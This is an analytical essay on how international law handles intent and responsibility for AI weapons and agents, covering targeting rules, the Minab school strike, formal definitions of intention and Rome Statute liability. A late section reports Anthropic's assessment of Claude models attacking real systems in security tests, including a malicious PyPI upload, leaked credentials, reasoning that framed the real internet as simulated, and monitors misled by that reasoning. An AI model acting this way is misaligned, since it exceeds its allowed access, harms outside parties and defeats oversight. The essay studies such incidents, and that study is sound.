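# Intent, responsibility and treaty limits for AI systems in international law

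## The legal rules and the kinds of system at issue

International law governs relations between states and, since the twentieth century, has also applied to individuals who commit the gravest crimes. States make most of it by concluding treaties and by following common practices that they accept as law. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help to choose targets in war and carry out long tasks with little supervision. When they cause harm, lawyers must work out whose act it was and whether anyone intended it. Governments that want to prevent the harm would face the separate difficulty of writing and enforcing international limits on computer programs.

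In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, the legal scholar Antonio Coco (2026) describes a hypothetical case that raises most of these problems. A general sends an autonomous weapon into a city where fighting is under way, knowing that it has misidentified civilians as fighters before. Under pressure to show results, the general dismisses concerns about false positives and lets the weapon operate on its own. It misidentifies a school as an enemy compound and strikes it, killing dozens of children and teachers.

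The case raises four separate legal questions. The first is whether the general, or anyone who built or operated the weapon, committed a crime, which depends largely on what each of them knew and intended. The second is whether the general's state broke the law, which is possible even when no court could convict any of its soldiers. The third is whether the machine, which made the fatal identification, could itself be guilty of anything. Most scholars reject that idea, as Coco reports, though a few argue that sufficiently independent systems might one day be held responsible for their own actions. The fourth is whether a treaty already prohibited such weapons. For a state that had joined such a treaty, using the weapon would be unlawful whatever it hit.

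### Four bodies of law

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties may fight once a conflict exists. Its main treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their two Additional Protocols of 1977. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) stresses that these rules apply to every warring party, regardless of the reasons for the war or which side's cause is just.

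The law on resort to force governs whether a state may go to war at all. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of another state. The two accepted exceptions are self-defence and force authorised by the UN Security Council. Lawyers keep this law strictly separate from IHL. Repelling an invasion would therefore not excuse the strike on the school, and a perfectly aimed strike on a barracks would still be part of an unlawful war if the general's country was the invader.

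International criminal law holds individuals responsible for genocide, crimes against humanity, aggression and war crimes (serious violations of international humanitarian law). The Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, covers people who order, assist or fail to prevent a crime as well as those who carry it out. A prosecutor has to prove both the harmful conduct and mens rea, the mental element of the crime, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Recklessness means seeing a serious, unjustified risk and going ahead anyway, but Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge by default.

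The law of state responsibility determines when a state must answer for breaching any of its international obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. Conduct is an internationally wrongful act if it breaches an obligation of the state and is attributable to that state, meaning that the law treats it as the state's own. The Articles themselves require neither fault nor damage, as Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) point out in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Whether a state must have meant to do wrong depends on the particular obligation. We therefore have to look at the rules on targeting before we can say whether the general's state is responsible for the school.

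### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three rules of IHL matter most for a strike like this one, and Additional Protocol I spells them out.

- **Distinction** obliges the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. If there is doubt about a building that normally serves civilians, such as a school, the attacker must presume that it is civilian.
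- **Proportionality** forbids an attack when the civilian harm to expect from it is excessive in relation to the military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- **Precautions** are the steps that those who plan or decide on an attack must take to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose their means and methods with care, and keep up that care throughout the operation.

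Distinction is at issue because the general's weapon hit a civilian object. Proportionality depends on a forecast, and a forecast made for an enemy compound doesn't apply to a building full of children. The general's knowledge of earlier errors bears most directly on precautions, because it was a reason to check. The Protocol's ban on indiscriminate attacks, reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, also concerns the weapon itself, since it covers attacks with a means of combat that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". If the system was bad enough at telling people apart, its use in that city was unlawful without any new treaty.

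The answers can differ widely, as a strike in Iran shows. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against the country, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A preliminary American military inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible. The building had once been part of the naval base next door, and an American intelligence database still listed it as military about a decade after it became a school.

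*When Intelligence Fails*, an analysis in the online law journal Just Security, found a violation of distinction on the face of it, although the United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief about the target is enough to comply. It identified the failure to check the old entry as a separate violation of the duty of precautions. It described a war crimes prosecution under the Rome Statute as unlikely to succeed, because nobody in the chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. It suggested that dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law, was a better fit.

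A UN fact-finding mission took a harsher view in September 2026. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, and the US State Department rejected the findings. Some of this disagreement is about facts, and in October The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the Pentagon had still not published its investigation. Some of it may come from the choice of crime. Just Security tested the strike against the crime of intentionally attacking civilian objects, whereas the mission relied on indiscriminate attack, a war crime that Bo and colleagues observe has no international definition.

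In March, the same mission had already declared that the American and Israeli attacks and Iran's retaliation all ran counter to the UN Charter, Reuters reported (Le Poidevin, 2026). That finding falls under the law on resort to force, so it would stand even if every missile had hit a military target.

### How a rule comes to bind a state

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Governments sign the text, but in most cases a state's obligations begin only when it ratifies the treaty, which means formally confirming its consent, often after a vote in parliament. The United States, for example, has joined neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute, so it has no obligations under either treaty.

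Treaties can ban a whole class of weapons, including autonomous ones. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) counts mines among the oldest autonomous weapons, since pressure or a magnetic field sets them off with no person involved, and the 1997 Ottawa Convention prohibits anti-personnel mines. No treaty yet bans weapons like the general's. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Anews reported that at their review conference in November 2026, the parties gave their expert group two more years and left open whether the resulting text would be binding.

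RULAC's *Use of force*, a page of an online guide to the law of armed conflict, defines custom as unwritten rules that come from a general practice accepted as law. These rules exist independently of any treaty and bind all states, except a state that persistently objected while the rule was forming. The United States therefore cannot set aside the targeting rules by staying out of Protocol I, since both the Protocol's definition of a military objective and its duty to verify targets are custom, according to Just Security. The weakness of custom is that it depends on practice, and there may be little practice for a new technology.

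Soft law consists of declarations and commitments that states make without being legally bound by them. In 2019, the CCW's expert group agreed on guiding principles, one of which holds that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. Ignoring that principle would not by itself break international law. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiations on autonomous weapons, but the resolution does not oblige any state to negotiate. A non-binding text can still describe binding rules. The Articles on State Responsibility, for example, are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard them as a statement of customary law.

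### Three kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. States are still negotiating the exact definition. According to Bo and colleagues, makers or users program these weapons with target profiles, which are general descriptions that the sensors can recognise, and the weapon attacks when something in its surroundings matches a profile. The person who launches it may therefore not know exactly what it will strike, or where and when. Mines work this way without AI. A military drone is not autonomous if a remote pilot chooses each target. Some weapons are hard to classify, such as the Israeli Harop, which circles over an area until it detects a target that meets preset conditions.

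Decision-support systems propose targets or actions for a person to approve or reject. The best-known example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who said that the Pentagon relied on it to identify priority targets and to help choose the weapons. On present evidence, the Minab school strike belongs in this category. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that no available reporting establishes that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school, and the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that humans kept the final say. If Coco's general had used such a system, the school would have appeared on a list and somebody would have had to approve it as a target.

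How well that approval works as a check depends on how quickly targets are generated. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite reports that American forces engaged about 5,000 targets in 96 hours early in the campaign, and that the Pentagon hopes eventually to generate up to 1,000 an hour. The first figure averages about 52 an hour, and the second would mean a new target every 3.6 seconds. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that at such speeds people end up approving what the software proposes instead of examining the underlying intelligence, and that automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, makes this worse. With enough analysts, a military could in principle still check each target, so the figures alone do not prove that nobody looked. But they do suggest that the distinction between a weapon that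 decides and a person who approves is less clear in practice than in theory.

A general-purpose AI agent is a large language model that a company has trained on vast amounts of text and connected to tools, so that it can search for information, write and run programs, and pursue a task over many steps from a short instruction. These agents are not designed as weapons, but the same model that drafts letters in an office can sort intelligence for an air force. Woodcock and Dorsey point to reports that the US military built two such models, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude, into Maven.

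AI agents fit the existing rules least well. International humanitarian law applies only in connection with armed conflict, and an agent can do damage in peacetime, for example by breaking into computer networks. Its operator may also be a private company acting without government orders, which makes it uncertain whether the agent's conduct can be attributed to a state.

### Why opacity and unpredictability matter

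Lawyers writing about these systems worry about opacity and unpredictability, which are easy to confuse. A system is opaque when people cannot explain why it acted as it did. Modern AI is often opaque because its behaviour comes from numbers learned in training rather than rules an engineer wrote. A system is unpredictable when people cannot tell beforehand what it will do. A pressure mine is unpredictable but not opaque, because its mechanism is easy to understand but nobody knows who will step on it.

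Unpredictability causes trouble for every rule that requires people to foresee consequences. A commander who does not know where a weapon will fire can hardly verify the target or weigh the likely civilian deaths. Criminal law has the same difficulty, because guilt depends on what a person foresaw. But it matters what was unpredictable. Suppose the general's weapon misidentifies one target in a hundred, each error being independent of the others. Nobody could predict which targets it would misidentify, but over 300 engagements the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A general with those figures could have predicted an error like the one at this school, though not that particular error. Much of the criminal case would depend on whether that amounts to knowledge or only to recklessness.

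Opacity later makes it harder for investigators to reconstruct what happened and what each person could have known. Bo and colleagues suggest that digital logs could make some decisions easier to trace than they are in ordinary warfare. Even complete logs would not solve what Coco and others call the problem of many hands, which arises because programmers, companies, officers and politicians all contribute to what a system does. Before the Minab strike, for example, an analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database. Other staff left the old entry in place for years, and officers at US Central Command reportedly used it to draw up the strike coordinates.

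## Can a machine have intent in the legal sense?

In Coco's hypothetical case, complete logs of the school strike might show that only the weapon, and no person, picked out the school. Saying that the weapon therefore intended the strike could mean several things. It could mean that the weapon had an aim, in that it adjusted its behaviour to bring about a result, as a heat-seeking missile does when it turns to follow an aircraft. It could mean that the weapon had a guilty mind, such as an intention to kill civilians or a willingness to take a risk it knew was unjustified. Or it could mean that the weapon was a legal person, able to have duties and to stand trial for breaching them.

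An agent can have an aim without having a guilty mind. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) mentions an adult who uses a five-year-old to deliver illegal drugs. The child aims to deliver the parcel but lacks the capacity for criminal guilt, so in general only the adult is liable.

Having a guilty mind would not make a machine a legal person. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, assumes that an algorithm could intend harm and still concludes that it cannot commit a crime, because it is not a legal person. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, use similarly careful wording when they warn of AI agents doing things that would be illegal if humans did them.

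A legal person does not need a mind of its own. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, as Shruti Rajagopalan observes in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). They have always acted through human officeholders, whom a court can find, question, prosecute and replace. Rajagopalan argues that AI agents are in the reverse position because they act without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable human who is responsible for them.

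### Aiming at a school and mistaking one

Criminal lawyers distinguish two kinds of intent, which Ashton describes mainly from English and American law. A person directly intends a result if they act in order to bring it about, even if success is unlikely. An assassin who hits the target with a very long shot still intended to hit it. A person obliquely intends a result that is not their aim but is practically certain to follow. Ashton's example is someone who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers will die. English courts have accepted oblique intent as enough for murder in some cases, and Article 30 of the Rome Statute also covers a person who is aware that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

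Computer scientists have no agreed definition of intention for artificial agents. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls this an open problem and cites a standard textbook whose authors call attempting a definition "the road to hell". Under one counterfactual approach that has proved useful, an agent intends an outcome if it would have chosen differently had its choice not affected that outcome.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turned this idea into mathematics. They assume an agent that assigns a number, its utility, to each way the world could turn out, and that picks the action with the highest expected utility (EU), meaning the average weighted by probability. Suppose the agent does *a* when it could have done *b*. It intends to affect an outcome *O* if

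EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with *O* fixed as *a* would have made it)

and if no smaller part of *O* would satisfy the condition. Once the agent has *O* for free, in other words, it has no further reason to prefer *a*. The requirement that *O* be as small as possible keeps out side effects that played no part in the choice.

A weapon that aims at the school might gain 10 units of utility if the school is destroyed and lose 1 for using a missile. Firing is worth 9 and holding fire is worth 0, so it fires. If the school were certain to burn down anyway, holding fire would be worth 10, so the weapon would not fire. The weapon therefore intended to destroy the school.

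The result is different for a weapon that mistakes the school for an enemy compound. Suppose it gains 10 for destroying a compound, loses 50 for destroying a school and loses 1 for using the missile, and it assigns a 97 per cent probability to the building being a compound. Firing is worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 50 − 1 = 7.2, so this weapon also fires. Now suppose that the building was going to be destroyed anyway if it was a compound. Holding fire would be worth 9.7, so the weapon would not fire, which shows that destroying a compound was the reason for the attack. Suppose instead that the building was going to be destroyed anyway if it was a school. Holding fire would be worth −1.5, so the weapon would still fire. It therefore destroyed a school without intending to.

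This calculation relies on a refinement by Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, who fix an outcome only in particular circumstances, such as those in which the building really is a compound. Under the older definition, the result depends heavily on how the analyst describes the outcome. If the outcome is "the building at these coordinates is destroyed", fixing it makes holding fire worth 8.2, and the misclassifying weapon did intend that outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the choice of variables. A prosecutor would have to specify what the weapon supposedly intended, because it could intend to destroy this building without intending to destroy a school.

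Both definitions leave out oblique intent, as a third version of the weapon shows. It correctly identifies the school, has no preference about it, and fires at a compound next door, knowing for certain that the blast will destroy both. If the school's destruction were already guaranteed, the weapon would still have no reason to hold fire, so destroying the school was only a side effect. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition captures direct intent but not oblique intent. Yet Ashton expects algorithms to do harm mostly through side effects, because they pursue a single objective and lack common sense. A court that borrowed the formal definition unchanged would miss these cases. In war, even oblique intent would not settle whether an attack was lawful, because an attack that foreseeably harms civilians can still be proportionate.

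The misclassifying weapon looks more like recklessness. Ashton describes two hunters who agree that one of them will shoot whatever comes out of the bushes. If a person comes out and is killed, the shooter is guilty of causing death recklessly but not of murder, because he was unsure what he was shooting at. It would be murder if they had agreed to shoot even after recognising a person. The weapon likewise fired with a 3 per cent chance of hitting a school. Whether 3 per cent is too much depends on the harm at stake, so no single threshold fits every case.

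That 3 per cent was also the weapon's own estimate, which may have been far too low. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a separate measure, the degree of blameworthiness, as how much an action raised the probability of a bad outcome compared with an alternative. The degree is reduced if the alternative was burdensome. They would use the probability that the agent should have believed. A doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings is not excused by an honest belief that it was safe. If test results implied a 20 per cent chance that such a building was a school, and holding fire imposed no extra burden, the strike's degree of blameworthiness would be 0.20 instead of 0.03.

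### Testing for intention from the outside

I assigned the numbers in these sums to the weapon myself, but a real neural network does not come with a list of its beliefs and values. Ashton is fairly optimistic that courts could look inside an algorithm in a way they cannot look inside a defendant's head, but concedes that some successful systems never explicitly predict the results of their actions.

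Ward and colleagues propose a test for intent that relies only on behaviour. It checks whether a system acts differently once an outcome is guaranteed. They tried it on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, with a user who reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under the test, this change shows that GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get an ambulance to the user.

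The same method can expose a system whose aim differs from the one its makers had in mind. Researchers trained an agent in the video game CoinRun to collect a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and carried on to the right, which showed that it had never intended to get the coin. A weapon trained to find enemy compounds might similarly respond to high walls, and its makers might not discover this until it encountered a school with high walls.

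The behavioural test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. It more likely refused because the added sentence made the request look more dangerous, but a naive reading of the test implies that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues prove that the test matches an agent's actual reasons if the agent always makes the best choice for its goals, however its environment changes, and switches only when it strictly gains. Real systems meet that condition only roughly.

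If an AI weapon struck a school, investigators could replay the scene in a simulator, adding only a clear sign that the building is a school. A weapon that aimed at schools would still fire, while one that had made a mistake should not. The result would be good evidence of the weapon's aim but not of its guilt, which requires some account of why the aim deserves condemnation.

### The argument over convicting machines

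The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy is the best-known defender of convicting machines. His paper *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) proposes three models of liability. Two hold the people who program or use the system liable. Under the third, direct liability, the machine itself is the offender. Abbott and Sarch report that Hallevy divides an offence into an external element (the conduct) and an internal one (the mental state), and argues that anything that satisfies both can be guilty, whether it is a human, a company or a machine. Since the law already convicts companies, Hallevy sees no substantive legal difference between convicting them and convicting AI.

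Abbott and Sarch look for the cases in which this would be most useful. They call them "hard AI crimes", in which a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and no identifiable person acted with criminal culpability. They start with Random Darknet Shopper, a program that artists gave $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on an online black market. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and the Swiss police seized it in 2015. That case is easy because the people who funded and exhibited the program are known. It would be hard if the program had been meant to buy supplies for college dormitories, had taught itself to shop on other sites, and had bought the Ecstasy in a way that its developers could not reasonably have foreseen.

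They also explain what could count as a guilty mind in a machine. On a common theory of criminal law, people are culpable when their conduct shows insufficient regard for interests that the law protects, whatever they privately feel. A company shows insufficient regard if it learns that its waste is leaking into a town's drinking water and changes nothing. An AI system might too, if it can take human interests into account but acts as though they matter little. A court could find that the system intended a result if it monitored its surroundings for ways to make that result more likely and adjusted its behaviour to match. The court could find that the system knew a fact if it consistently behaved as if that fact were practically certain.

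Critics reply that a machine is not a moral agent and that punishing it is like hitting a computer when it crashes. Abbott and Sarch find the first objection weaker, because legal culpability is a less demanding standard than moral responsibility. The objection to punishment is harder to answer. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that punishment must involve pain or other consequences that people normally consider unpleasant, and Abbott and Sarch accept that AI has no experiences. They suggest that deactivation might still set back a machine's interests in the limited sense that drought is bad for a plant, or that courts might convict machines without punishing them. I don't think either suggestion would give the families of the dead children much of what they would want from a trial.

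Some also worry that convicting a machine would shield guilty people. A general could blame the weapon, and a company could let a program with no assets take the conviction. But people can also be protected when the machine is not guilty. Ashton points out that an accomplice is normally liable only if somebody else committed the crime. If the algorithm's act is not a crime, its owner cannot be an accomplice to it. The owner may still be liable on other grounds, such as using the algorithm as a tool, but that generally requires the owner to have intended the harm.

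Abbott and Sarch conclude that AI should not be punished. They think a coherent theory of punishing it is possible, but that it would require radical legal changes, could harm innocent people connected with the system, and might encourage claims that machines have rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, together with wider civil liability. I think the case against punishing AI is even stronger in international law. Hallevy's argument relies on the analogy with companies, but the International Criminal Court can try only natural persons, so it could not try the company that built the weapon or the weapon itself.

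### Doing without the machine's intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, reject Hallevy's starting point. They argue that present AI agents do not have intentions in the way that humans do, so a rule that requires intention might let people escape liability by having software do the work. They propose objective standards, under which conduct is judged against a benchmark such as what a reasonable person would have done, rather than by what the actor had in mind. They consider the people who design, deploy and use the system to be the parties who really matter.

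Applied to the school, this approach replaces the question of the weapon's state of mind with whether a careful developer would have released a weapon with that error rate and whether a careful commander would have used it in a city. But these standards resemble negligence, which is less than the Rome Statute normally requires, so they are better suited to compensation claims and regulation than to war crimes trials.

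*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular rule, without making the system a legal person. Responsibility could then fall on a developer, deployer or user. Rules that depend on intent would keep that requirement, but courts would need evidence of what the system was doing and why.

### What Anthropic found in its own models

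Accidents provide some of the best evidence of this kind. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information by hacking a fictional target. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Nobody at the company had meant the models to attack outsiders, so the incidents come close to Abbott and Sarch's hard AI crimes, although somebody may have been careless with the configuration.

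In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, the model generally described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning, the text it produces as it works through a task.

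In July, Anthropic had taken such statements more or less at face value and reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that reading, saying it should not have made strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said. It now identified two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. By biased reasoning it meant that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue, and by recklessness it meant a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

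Researchers found the evidence for bias by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs that it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described incoming evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. It could evidently recognise the real internet, but something about the situation led the model to describe it otherwise.

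Anthropic also replayed the incident from chosen points with edited evidence, which follows the same logic as the behavioural test for intention. When stronger signs of a real system were added just before the model committed to the upload, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. Only an unmistakable statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 per cent of replays. So the model's belief that it was in a simulation does not adequately explain what it did, although certainty that it was not in one would have changed its behaviour.

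It is harder to say whether this was recklessness in the legal sense, which requires the actor to have seen the risk. There is some evidence that Mythos 5 did. At one point it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an actual attack and not acceptable, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When researchers interrupted replays shortly after it had settled on the plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in up to 88 per cent of its answers. By the time it published the package, that figure was close to zero. A human defendant with this record would have trouble denying awareness of the risk. For a model, the finding shows that information about the risk was available and affected its answers, but not that the model consciously disregarded the risk.

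The other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 confused a real company with a fictional one that had nearly the same name. In follow-up questions, it identified the company as real 89 per cent of the time, but also claimed 75 per cent of the time that it had permission to enter. When researchers added a notice to the company's system prohibiting access, the rate at which the model acted against the target fell from about 69 to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. Its mistake was therefore about authorisation, which it had hardly considered checking. An internal research model tested whether its internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. In replays from that moment, it backed off only 5.5 per cent of the time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon its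 impossible task, found that the command for doing so did not work, and then broke into an outsider's machine.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned tasks. The company was assessing its own products, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### Written reasoning as evidence

The Mythos 5 incident is a reason to treat a model's written reasoning more like a defendant's own account of events than like direct access to a mind, which criminal courts have always lacked. Models do not write down everything that influences them, and what they write can be self-serving. The model involved admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when researchers said their question was a private note the operators would not read, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. When researchers asked why it was continuing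 despite a risk it had just admitted, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 per cent.

Such reasoning can also persuade whoever reads it. One of Anthropic's automated monitors, itself an AI model, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the reasoning, but about half when the reasoning was removed. An investigator who begins with the model's explanation could be misled in the same way.

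Tools that try to read a model's internal activity offer a partial check. In 44 of 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, one such tool found signs that the model considered it real. But the tool's explanations can be made up, and Anthropic regards the result as inconclusive. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

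I would give the text different weight depending on what a court wanted to prove. If a model wrote that a building might be a school and then fired, the text is good evidence that the possibility had come up. If it wrote that the building was certainly a compound, or did not mention schools, that proves much less. Replays can help here, because investigators can rerun a system many times in the same situation with one fact changed, which they cannot do with a human defendant. Replays show what the system's choices depended on, which is most of what the formal definitions of intention require.

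Although these questions remain unsettled, states in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have taken the position that international humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not machines". On that view, the aims and errors of the weapon that struck the school matter as evidence about people, above all about what the general knew when sending it into the city.

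## Criminal liability of commanders, operators and developers

The general's knowledge matters so much because Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge for the material elements of a crime, unless a more specific rule applies. These elements are the conduct (launching the weapon), the circumstances (that the building was a school) and the consequence (the deaths). People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it, and they intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means being aware that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in that way.

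In Coco's example, the general meant to launch the weapon but did not want to kill children. A conviction at the International Criminal Court (ICC) would therefore depend on how certain the law requires the general to have been that the weapon would attack civilians.

### How certain is certain enough

ICC judges have given different answers. Continental European lawyers recognise two strong forms of intent, purpose and near-certainty, which correspond to direct and oblique intent in English law. They also recognise a weaker form close to recklessness, *dolus eventualis*, in which a person sees that harm may result and accepts it.

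As Badar (2009) recounts in *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute*, the judges who sent the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga to trial ruled in 2007 that Article 30 covers all three forms. A year later, in the case against Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui, the same chamber avoided relying on the weakest form. In 2009, the judges in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba rejected that form and required "virtual certainty". *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes* (Greipl, 2023) describes this requirement as the court's leading view today. The judges who convicted Katanga in 2014 worded the test differently, requiring that it be nearly impossible for the accused to foresee that the consequence would not occur.

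Unpredictable weapons make this hard to prove. Massingham and McKenzie, in *Weapons reviews*, give the example of a machine that has rewritten its own code and overridden a prohibition on targeting civilians. Its operator might not have been virtually certain that it would target civilians.

Most scholars think guilt requires much less certainty about the result when a person acts on purpose. Greipl imagines a soldier who sends a machine-learning weapon to kill a wounded enemy, intending the death, which would be a war crime. On the majority view, the soldier is guilty if the enemy dies, even if the death was unlikely. A minority reads "intent and knowledge" as requiring near-certainty here too, so a soldier who wanted the death could escape liability by pointing to the weapon's unpredictability.

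The case becomes harder if the weapon kills a different wounded soldier. The first soldier may be guilty of attempting to kill the intended victim, but lawyers disagree about liability for the actual victim's death. English and Italian law would generally transfer the intent from one victim to the other. The prevailing German approach would treat the death as negligent killing, which is not a crime under the Rome Statute. The ICC has no express rule on this, and Greipl points out that the court must interpret ambiguous provisions in favour of the accused.

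### The wider standard for attacks on civilians

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did not require defendants to be virtually certain of the results of their acts. Additional Protocol I makes it a war crime to attack civilians "wilfully". The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol interprets that word to include recklessness, which it describes as the attitude of someone who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening".

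The tribunal followed this approach in its judgments against Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, and Pavle Strugar, who commanded Yugoslav forces that shelled Dubrovnik. Coco concludes that, if the same standard applied to the school strike, the general could be guilty as a principal perpetrator for knowingly deploying a weapon that misidentified civilians.

The commentary excludes ordinary negligence, in which a person acts without thinking about the consequences. But *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) notes that the commentary also treats a failure to seek precise information as blameworthy and deserving of at least disciplinary punishment. Just Security similarly suggested that dereliction of duty was a better charge than a war crime for the strike on Minab.

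The ICC does not have to follow the Yugoslavia tribunal, and its own statute is narrower, covering "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites an ICC decision for the view that war crimes of this kind require direct intent. On that reading, a general who was certain that civilians would die would be guilty of this crime only if those civilians were the target. The tribunal closed in 2017, so its wider standard now matters mainly to national courts and any future tribunal.

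### Three per cent or 95 per cent

Suppose tests showed that the weapon mistakes civilians or civilian buildings for military targets in 3 per cent of engagements, and that the general had read the results. A single strike then carries a 3 per cent risk of error. If the errors are independent of each other, the chance of at least one in 100 strikes is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.952

or about 95 per cent. The standards give different results for the two figures.

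| Standard | One strike (3%) | 100 strikes (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Not met | Not met |
| Virtual certainty | Not met | Probably not met, because there is still about a one-in-twenty chance of no error |
| Recklessness | Met if the general accepted the risk without good reason | Easier to prove, because the general expected errors |
| Negligence | Met if a careful commander would have checked the target or held fire | Met if a careful commander would not have begun the campaign without better safeguards |

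The relevant figure should depend on what the accused decided. An operator who approves targets one by one makes 100 decisions, each with a 3 per cent risk, and is never close to certain of an error. A general who releases the weapon for a campaign of 100 engagements makes one decision, for which 95 per cent is the better figure. It may not matter that the general would not know which building the weapon would hit by mistake. Greipl observes that someone who fires into a group without choosing a victim intends harm to whoever is hit.

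The probability passes 99 per cent at 152 engagements and reaches about 99.99 per cent at 300. At the pace American forces reportedly reached early in the Iran campaign, a weapon would complete 152 engagements in under three hours.

A court would still have good reason to hesitate before convicting anyone on this basis. An army that fires thousands of ordinary shells also knows that some will go astray and kill civilians. If that knowledge were enough, almost every commander in a long war, however careful, would be a war criminal. A prosecutor would need to show something more, such as that the general declined to use an easy way of reducing the errors. But that evidence concerns whether the risk was justified, which matters for recklessness, not for virtual certainty. The 95 per cent figure is therefore more useful for proving that the general foresaw a serious risk than for satisfying Article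 30.

Under a recklessness standard, even a 3 per cent chance of hitting a school might be enough for liability. The ICRC's wording sets no minimum probability, so much would depend on whether the risk was justified. It would be hard to justify if ten more minutes of surveillance would have revealed the children and nothing was urgent. The same risk might be acceptable if the supposed compound was about to launch rockets at a city.

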